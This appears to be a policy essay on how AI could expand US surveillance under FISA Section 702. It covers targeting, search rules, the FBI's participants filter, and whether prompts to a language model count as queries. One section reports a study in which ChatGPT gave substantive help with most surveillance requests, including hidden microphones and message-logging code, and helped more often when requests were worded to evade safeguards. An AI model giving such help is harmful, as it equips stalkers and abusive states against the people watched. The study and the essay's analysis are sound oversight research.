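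OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to deploy its models in the Pentagon's classified environments (Hussain and Vincent 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*). Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could turn its access to commercial models into a powerful surveillance tool against Americans. Access alone doesn't show that the Pentagon has done this.

There is even less public evidence of how agencies use AI on Section 702 data. *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead*, by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, quotes a press account of Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon. According to that account, Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use its technology on classified material collected under FISA, but this is not evidence that the NSA did so.

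*S. 4402* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in April 2026, is a good guide to what the agencies haven't made public. The bill would require a report on every AI system with access to raw, unminimized FISA information. The report would have to name each system, identify who built it, explain how the agency tested it, give the date it first got access, and disclose whether the FISC had ruled on its use. The bill calls for both public and classified versions.

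### What ChatGPT will help build

An organization can get some of these capabilities without a Palantir contract. Hussain and Vincent tested how much the public version of ChatGPT would help. They wrote 55 plain requests in seven categories, including planning camera networks, profiling individuals, writing surveillance code and inferring private traits. They entered each request once, in a new session and without logging in, between March and May 2026.

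ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests, or 60 percent. For example, it explained how to install hidden microphones in an apartment, and wrote software to log a Telegram group's messages and identify its most influential members. It helped with six of seven requests about physical infrastructure, but only two of seven about automated surveillance systems that run with little human review. It also helped with four of 11 requests about disinformation and censorship. Excluding those 11, it helped with 29 of 44, or 66 percent. ChatGPT helped somewhat more often with a second set of 55 requests, worded to get around its safeguards.

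These percentages describe only the requests tested, not how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain and Vincent chose the requests to cover a range of tasks, and they say no fixed list could represent everything people might ask. One person judged all the answers, although two AI models that judged them separately agreed with that person between 84.5 and 95.5 percent of the time. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model version the public site uses, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

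The study also had no comparison with a web search. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information is probably available in manuals and forums, but argue that a chatbot adds something by combining it and adapting it to the user's situation. They expect this to matter most to unskilled people and states with limited technical capacity. The NSA can hire engineers, so the study is more relevant to small police forces and poorer governments. In one real case, OpenAI banned accounts in February 2025 that it linked to China and that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media for human rights protests.

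### Errors that pass down the line

Each step in the pipeline uses the previous step's output, so early mistakes carry forward. Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for "he", "she" and "it". If Selim writes to a colleague that *o* sent the parts, a model translating the message has to guess which one he meant. "She sent the parts" could make Dana look like the shipper when Selim meant a man in his own office. The summary would repeat the mistake, the ranking would move Dana up, and an analyst who doesn't read Turkish would see nothing wrong.

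Small error rates add up in the same way. If transcription, translation, matching and summarizing were each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 81 percent of the time.

Models can also invent information, and their fluent writing makes it hard to spot. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. Models also produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and the article argues that analysts who repeat these in their own reports can spread an illusion of understanding.

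The agencies' safeguard is human review. Kosiba promised that a person would always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law, and DHS relies on officers to check ELITE's addresses. An officer can compare an address with the warrant it came from in a minute. But the only sure way to find what a model left out of its summary of a million-token file is to read the file, which would use up the hours the agency wanted to save.

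### Screening for rare cases

Even a very accurate model flags mostly the wrong people when it looks for something rare. Suppose an agency screens 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are real cases, such as people helping to plan an attack. The model detects 95 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 950 real cases, misses 50, and wrongly flags 99,990 other people. Of the roughly 101,000 people flagged, about one in 106 is a real case.

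The list is still useful, because an analyst picking someone at random before the screening had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a real case. But a flag alone is very weak evidence against any particular person. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent, or one in 10,500.

The next table compares that screening with two alternatives, using the same detection and false-alarm rates.

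| People screened | Real cases among them | Real cases flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million members of the public | 1,000 | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| The 100,940 people flagged, in a second and independent test | 950 | 903 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 350,000 chosen targets, if one in ten is a real case | 35,000 | 33,250 | 3,150 | 91% |

A second test helps a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Running the same model again on the same messages would repeat many of the errors, so the second test would need new information, such as travel records. To get it, the agency would have to acquire more data about 100,000 mostly innocent people.

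The last row shows that the same model is far more reliable when analysts choose people for a reason, because real cases are much more common among them. This advantage of targeting is independent of privacy law. An agency that ranked the 17.5 million profiles of targets' correspondents would lose most of this advantage, because the agency would again be searching for rare cases among people whom nobody had chosen.

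The 95 percent figure would also be hard to establish. If an agency had only 20 past plotters to test the model on and the model caught 19, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to nearly 100 percent. Future plotters might also behave differently from past ones.

Hussain and Vincent cite a history of SKYNET, an NSA program that analyzed communications metadata from 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. A 1 percent false-alarm rate on that population would wrongly flag about 550,000 people.

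The NSA also screens foreigners who apply to travel to the United States. At the request of the National Vetting Center, a federal coordinating body, it queries Section 702 data for applicants' connections to terrorism and, since a 2024 expansion, to international drug trafficking. PCLOB describes these as queries, with no AI model scoring the applicants. An actual message between an applicant and a smuggler is much better evidence than a risk score. Still, nearly all travelers are innocent, so the rate of mistaken matches matters here too. The NSA told PCLOB that the expansion gave it an "unparalleled" ability to find connections to crime, but that does not show how often the matches are mistaken. The State Department and DHS make the final decisions about who may enter.

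### When a machine reads instead of a person

AI could also protect privacy. If a model reads every file and analysts open only 1 percent, no person reads the rest. If Dana mentions her divorce in an email to Selim about valves, an analyst skimming his mailbox would see it, but a model told to report only on shipments could leave it out. This is an improvement for someone who mainly fears strangers reading their mail.

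It does little to ease the fear of what the agency might do with the information. The government still holds the email, and an analyst can later ask a model about Dana's marriage as easily as about her valves. How much she gains depends on what the agency lets people ask and whether it records their questions.

AI might also catch analysts who break the rules. When FBI staff search Section 702 data, Justice Department auditors examine the search term, the date, the name of the person searching and the written justification. The FBI has its own team of seven auditors, who review every U.S. person query but only a sample of the others. The search records are short and mostly text, so a model could read all of them on the day the searches happened and send the doubtful ones to a person. It would produce false alarms, but an auditor could check each one in a few minutes, and they wouldn't put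 anyone under suspicion of terrorism.

Interested in faster checks, Congress ordered a study of near-real-time monitoring at the FBI but did not require the monitoring itself. In May 2025, ODNI concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to put the technology in place within a year.

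## How foreign targets are chosen

Audits of searches happen after the government has collected the messages. Separate rules govern whose messages it collects, and the main one is that analysts must choose each target individually. How much this rule limits the agencies depends on how much work each choice takes and what an analyst has to establish.

### The four parts of a targeting decision

An analyst who wants to collect Selim's email must first reasonably believe that he is foreign, but doesn't need proof such as a passport. The evidence might be a Turkish phone number, logins from Istanbul and messages about his office there. According to PCLOB, both the agency that nominates him and the agency that collects must conclude that every known user of the address is a non-U.S. person abroad. If Selim shared the account with a partner who had become an American citizen, the agencies couldn't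 use it as a selector.

This judgment can be wrong. Restore the Fourth's *Is FISA 702 A Domestic Surveillance Program* (2026) gives the example of an American who uses a VPN or Tor, which route internet traffic through other computers and can make it seem to come from abroad. An analyst with other evidence would probably notice, but one with only an internet address might not. AI could help catch these mistakes. Models have guessed Reddit users' locations from their posts, and a similar model could flag a supposed foreigner whose writing suggests they live in Ohio. This would help mostly after collection starts, when the agency has something to read.

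The analyst must also expect Selim to have foreign intelligence, which the law defines more loosely for foreigners. Information about a foreigner only has to relate to the United States' ability to protect itself from a threat such as terrorism, while information about an American has to be necessary to that ability. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the target must also meet a need in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which reflects guidance from the president. The framework helps agencies allocate "finite resources" to the most pressing questions. If analysis took fewer resources, agencies could pursue lower-priority questions too.

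Third, the agency must make a separate decision about each selector and write a factual explanation of why it qualifies. Selim's work address, personal address and phone number would require three explanations.

After collection starts, the agencies must keep checking that Selim is eligible, and stop if he flies to Chicago. When Justice Department reviewers find a violation, the government reports it to the FISC and Congress. According to ODNI, it is a violation to target foreigners without a sufficient basis to expect intelligence from them. The rules therefore give Selim some protection, although he would probably never learn of it. But the FISC judges see the mistakes that reviewers find, not the individual targeting decisions.

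### What "individually" limits

Section 702 differs from bulk collection because, as PCLOB points out, analysts choose each target individually. An agency collecting in bulk could take all the email passing through Istanbul and look for freight brokers later. Under Section 702, it needs a reason to pick Selim before it collects anything from him, and it must write that reason down. This protects most of his neighbors and gives auditors a record to check.

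Choosing targets one at a time doesn't keep the number small, though. In 2025, the government had 606 targets under the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause, and the court issued 278 orders for them. Under Section 702, the court issued only two approvals that year, and the agencies had 349,823 targets, 577 times as many. The comparison is imperfect because the 606 were people in the United States or Americans abroad, and the legal standard for targeting them is stricter, but it gives some idea of how much smaller a program is when a judge has to approve each person.

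Once the FISC's current authorization expires, the government will generally need a Title I order for each target unless Congress restores the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill. In June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order could proceed without the court's yearly review.

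The agencies haven't disclosed whether they use AI to nominate Section 702 targets, but AI would suit the work. A model could read Selim's mail, list his 50 correspondents, set aside Dana and the other Americans, and find ten people in Turkey, Pakistan and Dubai who probably know about the shipments. It could draft an explanation for each, citing particular messages. Once three analysts approved the drafts, the agency would have chosen ten more people individually, as the rule requires. The model could then read their mail and nominate others.

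At the four hours per target assumed earlier, the 2025 targets would have taken about 1.4 million hours to propose and review. If a model did the drafting and three analysts spent 15 minutes each checking it, a target would take 45 minutes and the same hours would cover about 1.9 million targets. If the analysts spent five minutes each, the hours would cover 5.6 million targets, and the program would still meet the official definition of targeted collection.

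Faster review would also be worse. An analyst who has to write a justification may discover that there isn't a good one. The Justice Department has suggested that the burden of writing justifications is one reason the FBI's searches for Americans have fallen steeply. A model can write a plausible justification for almost anyone, so a reviewer would have to check it against the messages it cites, and five minutes may not be enough.

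Even with automation, each target would still have to be foreign, abroad and connected to a certified topic, so the agencies couldn't lawfully target everyone in Istanbul. The topics are broad, though. "Foreign governments and related entities" plausibly covers diplomats, civil servants, and many of the contractors, lobbyists and journalists who talk to them. Agencies short of analysts have to pick the most promising people from that group, but with enough automation they could target nearly all of them.

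### The number of targets

ODNI has published estimates of the number of Section 702 targets for each year since 2013.

| Year | Targets | Change from previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 89,138 | |
| 2014 | 92,707 | +4% |
| 2015 | 94,368 | +2% |
| 2016 | 106,469 | +13% |
| 2017 | 129,080 | +21% |
| 2018 | 164,770 | +28% |
| 2019 | 204,968 | +24% |
| 2020 | 202,723 | −1% |
| 2021 | 232,432 | +15% |
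| 2022 | 246,073 | +6% |
| 2023 | 268,590 | +9% |
| 2024 | 291,824 | +9% |
| 2025 | 349,823 | +20% |

The number of foreign targets has nearly quadrupled, but nothing published attributes the growth to AI. ODNI gives only general reasons for changes, such as operational priorities, world events, technical capabilities and targets' behavior, and links the dip in 2020 partly to the COVID-19 pandemic. The fastest growth, from 2017 to 2019, came before today's language models existed, so the 20 percent rise in 2025 could have happened without AI. The new drug certification may account for some of that rise, but the published total doesn't separate targets by topic. AI can't be ruled out, because "technical capabilities" could include it.

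The count is also an uncertain measure of how many people the agencies watch. An agency counts each selector as a separate target unless it knows that several belong to the same one, which can make the total too high. The total can also be too low, because a group or company can count as a single target. Better software for matching records would distort the trend further. If it showed that three accounts counted as separate targets all belonged to Selim, the official number would fall by two even though the agencies collected the same messages.

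### What the compliance rate measures

From June 2021 through November 2024, the NSA's targeting compliance rate was at least 99.82 percent and the FBI's at least 99.96 percent. According to PCLOB, the government bases these rates on the number of incidents in a period divided by the average number of selectors in use. Incidents include mistaken collection, delays in stopping collection, missing documentation and late notifications. PCLOB's staff conclude that the agencies are overwhelmingly not targeting Americans or targeting foreigners without a valid purpose.

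That is good evidence about the kinds of mistakes that show up in the records, especially since the Justice Department reviews every NSA decision instead of a sample. But the rate includes only incidents that someone identified, and a late form counts the same as the collection of an American's email. The rate also doesn't measure whether the targets were worth choosing. If Selim's mail contained only freight quotes, the decision to target him would still have complied with the rules, provided the analyst's expectation was reasonable. An agency could target two million people, learn something useful from a few thousand of them and still report a rate above 99.8 percent.

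Section 702 information contributed to 24 percent of the NSA's intelligence reports in 2025, and 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief that year contained some. These are the best available figures on the program's usefulness. They show that it is valuable, but they don't measure what share of its targets produced useful information.

A constant incident rate also means more mistakes as the program grows. If each target had one selector, a rate of 0.18 percent would mean about 630 incidents per six-month reporting period at the 2025 number of targets, and about 3,400 with 1.9 million targets.

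### How the foreign category widens

In 2024 Congress expanded Section 702 without changing the definition of a U.S. person. The government can now target more foreigners and compel more companies to assist, and the law requires procedures for vetting foreign travelers.

The first change expanded the definition of foreign intelligence to cover the international production, distribution or financing of illicit synthetic drugs, opioids, cocaine and other drugs that drive overdose deaths, as well as the chemicals used to make them. Many people abroad know something about this trade without taking part in it, such as a chemical wholesaler's clerk or a bank employee who handles a trafficker's deposits.

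The FISC rejected the government's first application for a drug certification in February 2025, on what ODNI (2025) called narrow grounds. The court accepted the category but objected that the NSA's and CIA's rules for searching and sharing the data didn't adequately reflect the stricter "necessary" standard for information about Americans. PCLOB reports that the court thought the new category was especially likely to bring in information that failed this standard, including evidence of Americans' drug crimes. The agencies amended the rules, and the court approved the certification in April.

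Only the NSA and CIA may use the raw data for their own analysis. They may share it with the FBI and other law enforcement agencies only after minimization. The government told the court that extra limits on sharing evidence of crimes would help keep the certification from becoming "an instrument of ordinary crime control". These safeguards mainly protect Dana and don't reduce the number of foreigners who became eligible.

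It isn't clear how much the agencies needed the new drug category. CIA director John Ratcliffe testified in March 2025 that Section 702 information was responsible for 90 percent of the agency's successful interdictions of synthetic drugs. The court approved the drug certification a month later, so those successes must have come from targets chosen under the older categories.

The second change affects which companies must help. In 2022 the FISC ruled that a company the government had tried to compel was not a communications provider under the law, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Congress responded by adding any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Read literally, this could include an office landlord with access to a tenant's servers. The Justice Department promised Congress that it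 would apply the definition only to the type of technology company in the court case, and it told PCLOB that it has kept the promise. Because the promise is in letters and not in the statute, a later attorney general could abandon it without a vote in Congress.

The NSA's screening of travel applicants covers people no analyst has chosen as targets. The FISC approved these searches in 2023. The 2024 law requires procedures that make it possible to vet every foreign applicant, but it doesn't require the agencies to do so. PCLOB's staff suggest that current practice may fall short of what Congress wanted, so the agencies may face pressure to search more. The NSA isn't allowed to vet anyone it knows, or should know, is in the United States or lives there.

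When the NSA searches for an applicant, that person does not become a target or appear in the annual count. Checking every applicant was expensive when analysts had to read the results. For a few dollars or less, a model could read every message that mentions an applicant, so the main limit on these checks would be the number of people who apply.

### Detecting a pretext

The ban on reverse targeting forbids an agency from targeting someone abroad when its purpose is to target "a particular, known person" it believes to be in the United States. For example, an agency may not target Selim, who is abroad, in order to read the mail of Dana, who is in the United States.

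The written reason for choosing Selim could be true even if the analyst's real interest is Dana, because Selim does arrange suspicious shipments. A reviewer who suspected a pretext would therefore need to look at what the analyst did next. The analyst might open only Dana's messages, search for her name the following day, or drop Selim as a target once she stopped writing to him. An auditor could find such patterns by comparing targeting records with search logs, and an AI model could make that comparison for every target.

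Automated nominations would better hide an analyst's motive for choosing targets. Suppose an analyst interested in Dana asks a system to nominate valve importers in the eastern Mediterranean, and 20 of the 30 people it finds are her customers. Each file contains a good reason for the nomination, so a reviewer checking the files one at a time would find every decision sound. The reviewer would have to compare the files to notice that 20 of the people are connected to Dana.

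The bias could also arise without anyone intending it. A system might learn to nominate people who resemble past targets whose messages led to well-received reports. If officials tended to welcome reports that mentioned Americans, the system would favor foreigners who write to Americans. Nobody would have a "particular, known person" in mind, so the ban probably wouldn't apply, even though the agency would collect more of Americans' messages. Engineers could test for this by hiding data on American contacts and checking whether the nominations change. Reviewers would also need to see the instructions analysts gave the system, since those may be the only record of a motive.

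### What the executive order gives foreigners

The ban doesn't protect Selim himself. His main protection beyond the targeting rules is Executive Order 14086, which requires surveillance to be necessary to advance an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it, with regard for the privacy of people of any nationality. The order lists twelve legitimate objectives for signals intelligence and four prohibited ones, which include suppressing dissent and disadvantaging people because of their religion. Surveillance can count as necessary under the order even if it isn't the only way to get the information.

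Proportionality could become more important as AI reduces the labor needed to read each person's messages. A model that studies everything Selim has written intrudes on him more than an analyst who skims a few messages, so the agency should need a better reason to use it. The agency could reply that no person saw most of the mail. The order doesn't settle this argument or cap the number of people for whom surveillance can be proportionate.

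In September 2025 the oversight board published a review of how the agencies had carried out the order. According to ODNI, the review found that they had successfully updated their policies and procedures to comply. The order would be useless if the agencies had not written it into their rules, but the updates are weak evidence of how analysts weigh proportionality in a case like Selim's. The board has also shrunk. Its April 2026 report on Section 702 lists a single board member and was released as a staff report, without a vote by a quorum.

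Partly in response to European court rulings, the order also lets people in qualifying countries complain and ask for an independent review whose decisions bind the agencies. The United States has designated the European Union's members, Britain and some others as qualifying, but not Turkey, so Selim can't complain from Istanbul. A cousin in Munich could, but wouldn't learn whether the agencies had collected anything.

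### Should people abroad get less protection?

The main reform proposals wouldn't give people abroad the Fourth Amendment protection they now lack. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* infers that even if Congress required a warrant to search for Americans' messages, the government could still search for people abroad without one. Some AI companies' policies also make exceptions for foreign intelligence.

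One argument for this difference is that each government has special duties to its own citizens, who elect and fund it. Another is that Washington has less power over Selim than over Dana. Warrants are also a poor fit for much foreign intelligence, because the most useful source may be an official who has committed no crime. Foreigners can also benefit from the surveillance. PCLOB reports that Section 702 information helped foreign police stop an ISIS-inspired attack on a concert in Europe.

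The argument from power is weaker than it looks. The same staff report counts arrests by foreign partners and military action by U.S. partners among the program's successes. A mistake could therefore get a foreigner imprisoned or killed, and he can't vote against the people who made it. Special duties to citizens can justify giving Dana more protection than Selim, but they don't justify spying on Selim whenever it's useful, just as parents who owe more to their own children still may not read the neighbors' letters. The argument from need is strong for generals and terrorists but much weaker for an honest freight broker.

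Cheap analysis makes weak protection for foreigners harder to defend. When it cost $1,500 to examine a person, a low legal standard affected relatively few foreigners, because the agencies had to save their analysts for people who seemed important. At a few dollars each, the same standard could expose almost anyone abroad who knows something useful to this scrutiny. Giving foreigners less protection than citizens is defensible, but it is much harder to justify a standard that innocent people can meet and that doesn't limit how many of them the agencies may choose.

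## Searching collected messages for Americans

Selim's weak protection also affects Dana, because the agencies keep his messages, including the ones she wrote, and can later search them for information about her.

The NSA and the FBI collect data under Section 702 and pass parts of it to the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which analyzes terrorism intelligence. Each agency searches only the share it holds. The NCTC gets only data collected for counterterrorism, and the FBI generally gets only data on targets relevant to one of its open national security investigations. According to PCLOB, those targets made up 3.02 percent of all targets in 2025, or roughly 10,600. Suppose Selim is one of them.

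The FBI generally has to delete unreviewed messages no later than five years after the certification that authorized their collection expires. An email that Dana sends Selim in December 2026 falls under a certification that runs to March 2027, so agents could search for it until March 2032. But a coding error in a 2020 software update kept about 72.4 million FBI records, collected under several parts of FISA, past their deadline. FBI staff opened 130,514 of them after the deadline and sent out information from them 193 times.

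Dana can turn up in a search even if she never writes to Selim. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *The Value of U.S. Person Queries of FISA Section 702*, a search for an American can also return messages in which a target talks about that person. If Selim complains to a colleague that Dana's valves are late, a search for her name could find the complaint.

### The three-part test

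The agencies' procedures define a query as the use of one or more terms, generally keywords or identifiers, to retrieve the contents of Section 702 messages or their metadata, such as who sent them and when. A query is a U.S. person query if any of its terms is reasonably likely to identify a specific U.S. person.

Every query needs a foreign intelligence purpose, a factual justification and a narrow design. Suppose an FBI agent wants to search for Dana's email address. Personal curiosity isn't a valid purpose. An invoice showing that her valves went to the suspected firm would probably be enough justification, but a general suspicion of people who export to Turkey would not. A search for "Ohio" or for Dana's surname alone could be too broad even if the agent had excellent reasons to be interested in her.

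The test is harder to meet for Dana than for Selim because information about Americans must meet the stricter "necessary" standard. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which approved three of the certifications on March 18 of that year, explains that these searches need special rules because they usually reflect an interest in a particular American whom the agencies could not have targeted, and because they intrude on that person's privacy again after collection.

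Each agency adds its own steps. An FBI agent must write down the facts behind a U.S. person query and get a supervisor or FBI lawyer to approve it first, except in an emergency. NSA lawyers must approve any U.S. person query of message contents in advance. The CIA and the NCTC require a written statement of facts.

### What the search counts show

The number of U.S. person queries at the FBI has fallen steeply, while the other three agencies' total has risen.

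| Year | FBI | NSA, CIA and NCTC combined | FBI "sensitive" queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 | not available |
| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 | not available |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 | 227 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 | 839 |

The FBI's query total fell 94 percent from 2022 to 2025, although it rose by a third in 2025. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, classifies 3,934 of the 2025 queries as about the subject of an investigation and 786 as about a victim, such as a company that foreign hackers attacked.

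An earlier drop was even larger, from 3,171,012 U.S. person queries by the FBI in the first half of 2021 to 223,041 in the second. Until that year, FBI staff who searched several databases at once had to opt out of Section 702 data, and many searched it by accident. The FBI then made them opt in. But nearly all of the queries in the first half of the year came from one user, who ran several enormous batches to look for potential victims of a Russian cyber threat. One person with a tool for running many searches at once can therefore distort the statistics.

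Sensitive queries are searches for political, media or religious organizations, or for prominent people in them. The FBI's deputy director must approve queries about politicians and the media, and an FBI lawyer must approve those about religious figures. The number of sensitive queries nearly quadrupled from 2024 to 2025. The FBI told PCLOB that it had not formally studied why, but thought the likely causes were "significant operational need" and greater familiarity with the rules. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows which groups the FBI searched for more often.

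The counts omit many searches. An agent who searches for Dana's address fifty times adds one to the FBI's total, because the FBI counts unique terms. The NSA's figures include searches of message contents but not of metadata. A search for "valves" that returns Dana's emails doesn't count, because the word doesn't identify her.

The totals also depend on staff labeling their searches correctly. In a report covering September to November 2024, the government listed 2,275 U.S. person queries by the FBI and 56 queries that staff had wrongly recorded as not involving a U.S. person. Staff had also wrongly recorded 261 queries as involving a U.S. person, though 113 of those were deliberate tests. The Justice Department now audits every search the FBI identifies as a U.S. person query, but this helps much less with U.S. person queries the FBI fails to identify.

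Within those limits, compliance has improved. PCLOB reports that 98.66 percent of the FBI's U.S. person queries followed all the rules in the year after the 2024 law, and 99.3 percent met the three-part test. Reviews of 17 FBI field divisions, which covered searches for foreigners as well as Americans, found that 0.9 percent of searches failed the test overall, but about 12 percent (46 of 396) failed in one division. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) concluded that the widespread violations of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, and that most remaining ones were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. The office declined to conclude from one year of data that the problem was over.

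The inspector general's witnesses also worried that staff were avoiding searches they ought to run. The Justice Department told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff may be reading through Section 702 data by hand instead. An agent who reads all of Selim's mail will see everything Dana wrote to him without using a search term or getting approval to look at her messages, and the reading won't be counted as a search.

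### The participants filter

The FBI also had a faster way to get to Dana's messages. From 2014, one of its main systems for FISA data included a "participants filter". If an agent searched for Selim's address and the system returned all his mail, the agent could open a list of everyone who had communicated with him, see how often each person appeared, and pick Dana. The system would then show only her messages. The agent didn't have to give a reason or get anyone's approval, and the system kept no record of the choice.

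Justice Department lawyers noticed the tool while reviewing a field office in August 2024 and asked whether picking a name was a new query or just a way of sorting results. The FISC ordered the government to report back. In February 2025 the department concluded that picking a name was a query, because the software searched the raw data again with that participant's account as the search term. An agent who picked an American should therefore have followed the rules for U.S. person queries. The FBI switched the tool off on the department's instructions.

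The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described these findings in its March 2025 opinion. The department had no data showing whether past searches with the tool had complied with the rules. The FBI promised to explain to the court how any revived version would comply. Later that year, the FBI rebuilt the filter so that each use is logged as a query and brings up the standard prompts. The Justice Department approved the new version and informed the court, and the FBI turned the tool back on. These searches now count toward the FBI's total, so they may explain some of its rise in 2025, but no published breakdown shows how much.

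PCLOB's staff think the old filter probably did little harm, because nearly all the messages it showed were already in the first set of results. The Justice Department judged that if the original search met the three-part test, most searches with the filter would have met it too. According to the inspector general, the department's investigation found no evidence of improper searches for Americans. That finding is weak reassurance, because the system kept no record of who used the filter or whom they picked.

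The overlap argument is stronger, but it only concerns which messages the agent could see. The agent had grounds to look at Selim, but could then get a file on Dana with one more click, without any grounds. Nobody has to justify noticing her among hundreds of Selim's contacts, but the rules require a reason for singling her out.

### The 2026 opinion

Filter tools came up again in the FISC's next yearly review, and the court objected to them on March 17, 2026. The Brennan Center's April summary, *FISA Section 702* (2026), describes the new opinion as revealing continuing violations by the FBI.

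The opinion was still secret in late October. The 2024 law gives the government 180 days to finish a declassification review, so the review of an opinion issued on March 17 was due in mid-September. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported on September 24 that a potentially damning opinion was almost two weeks overdue, which fits that date. On October 29, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accused the administration of misusing Section 702 and breaking the law to hide it. Both accounts come from critics. Congress is deciding whether to renew the law while the public can't check which tools the court objected to, how many Americans they affected or what fix the court required.

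### Is a prompt a query?

The definition of a query assumes that someone enters a term and gets matching messages back. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* compares querying to using an internet search engine. An analyst using a language model can instead ask a question or give an instruction and get back newly written text. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using these models for foreign intelligence surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. Three prompts show where that is true.

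| What the analyst asks | Search term | U.S. person query? | What the analyst may learn about Dana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "What has Dana written to Selim since June?" | Dana's name and Selim's | Yes | A summary of her messages |
| "Who helps Selim with his shipments, and what does each of them do?" | Selim's name | Not on its face | A profile of her, if the model thinks she helps |
| "Read everything we collected this week and tell me what matters." | Probably none | Probably not | Anything the model picks out |

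The existing rules handle the question about Dana well. Because the question contains her name, the analyst needs a purpose, a justification and a suitably designed query, plus any approval the agency requires. In practice, though, a chat window might not recognize her name as a search term. The statute requires agencies to record each U.S. person term they use, and in 2019 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISC, held the FBI to that requirement. Engineers could meet it by making the software detect names, look up whether they belong to Americans and ask for a justification. Patel's argument is weakest here, because an agency that wants to follow the rules can do so.

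The question about Selim's helpers is harder. Selim is a foreigner, so the analyst must meet the three-part test but doesn't need the extra approval required to search for an American. But the answer might include a page about Dana. Whether the rules for Americans then apply could depend on how engineers built the software.

If an AI agent retrieves Selim's mail, notices Dana and then searches the database for her address, that second search is a U.S. person query by the reasoning in the participants filter case, even though the analyst never typed her name. But if the software loads all of Selim's mail into the model at once and the model picks out Dana, the software never searches the database for her. The department treated the filter as a query because it did more than sort earlier results, and a model reading mail already retrieved looks a lot like sorting. The analyst receives the same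 page about Dana either way, so an agency could avoid the approval requirement, deliberately or not, by giving the model more text at the start.

It's also unclear who would have to meet the test when software chooses the search. The procedures require "the person conducting the query" to have a proper purpose and a factual basis. The FISC has already faced a version of this problem with an NSA system that automatically searched Section 702 data for identifiers the agency was targeting under Executive Order 12333, without anyone confirming that the searches met the standard. The government argued that its policies kept those targets within FISA's definition of foreign intelligence, and that suspending the feature would "significantly degrade" the NSA's work.

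The court didn't think the evidence fully supported the government's conclusion. It ordered the government to explain how the searches met all three parts of the test, and whether the search terms could include Americans' identifiers. Automation therefore doesn't exempt a search from the rules. But the court let the system keep running while it waited for answers.

The request to read a week's messages fits the definition of a query worst, because "what matters" is hardly a keyword or an identifier. If the request isn't a query, the three-part test doesn't apply. If it is, it would probably fail the test, because a search of everything isn't reasonably tailored to avoid unnecessary material. So the broadest request an analyst can make might be either forbidden or unregulated, depending on whether it counts as a query under a definition written for search boxes. The request resembles the agent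 reading Selim's mail by hand, except that a person could never have read a whole week's collection.

Some of this reading may happen before anyone asks a question. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* discusses automated processing that the FISC recently approved for the NSA and the CIA. Most details are secret, but the article infers that the CIA's tool probably works like a modern search engine, which uses a language model to convert each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When an analyst types a request, the engine converts that too and retrieves the messages whose numbers are closest. Creating these lists means processing every message, including Dana's, without a query. The analyst's request would presumably still count as a query, because it retrieves messages.

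Automated processing can also affect how long an agency keeps messages. The FBI used standing alerts that marked records automatically, and the government investigated whether these alerts were running queries. Separately, the deletion software could treat a marked record as one that a person had reviewed and keep it longer than the rules allowed. In October 2024, the FBI switched off the last of the alerts under investigation, but it couldn't tell which marks they had made. An AI system that tags or summarizes every message could cause the same problem on a much larger scale if an agency's software counted the tags or summaries as human review.

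Restore the Fourth wants reform bills to cover every time a model under government contract takes in an American's communications. That would settle the two harder examples in Dana's favor. But it would also cover building an index, so the count could run into the millions and be of little use for telling which Americans anyone had singled out. Patel's argument holds for both harder examples, but the problem in them is that the model's answer can identify and describe an American whom the prompt didn't name.

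### Does it matter if only a machine reads the message?

One answer to these worries is that no one's privacy is affected when a machine reads their messages. Judge Richard Posner made this argument in *The Washington Post* in December 2005, days after *The New York Times* revealed the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. He wrote that machines can't invade privacy by collecting and processing data, since a computer isn't a sentient being. He also argued that computers keep most private information from reaching an intelligence officer, because they sift out what is useless.

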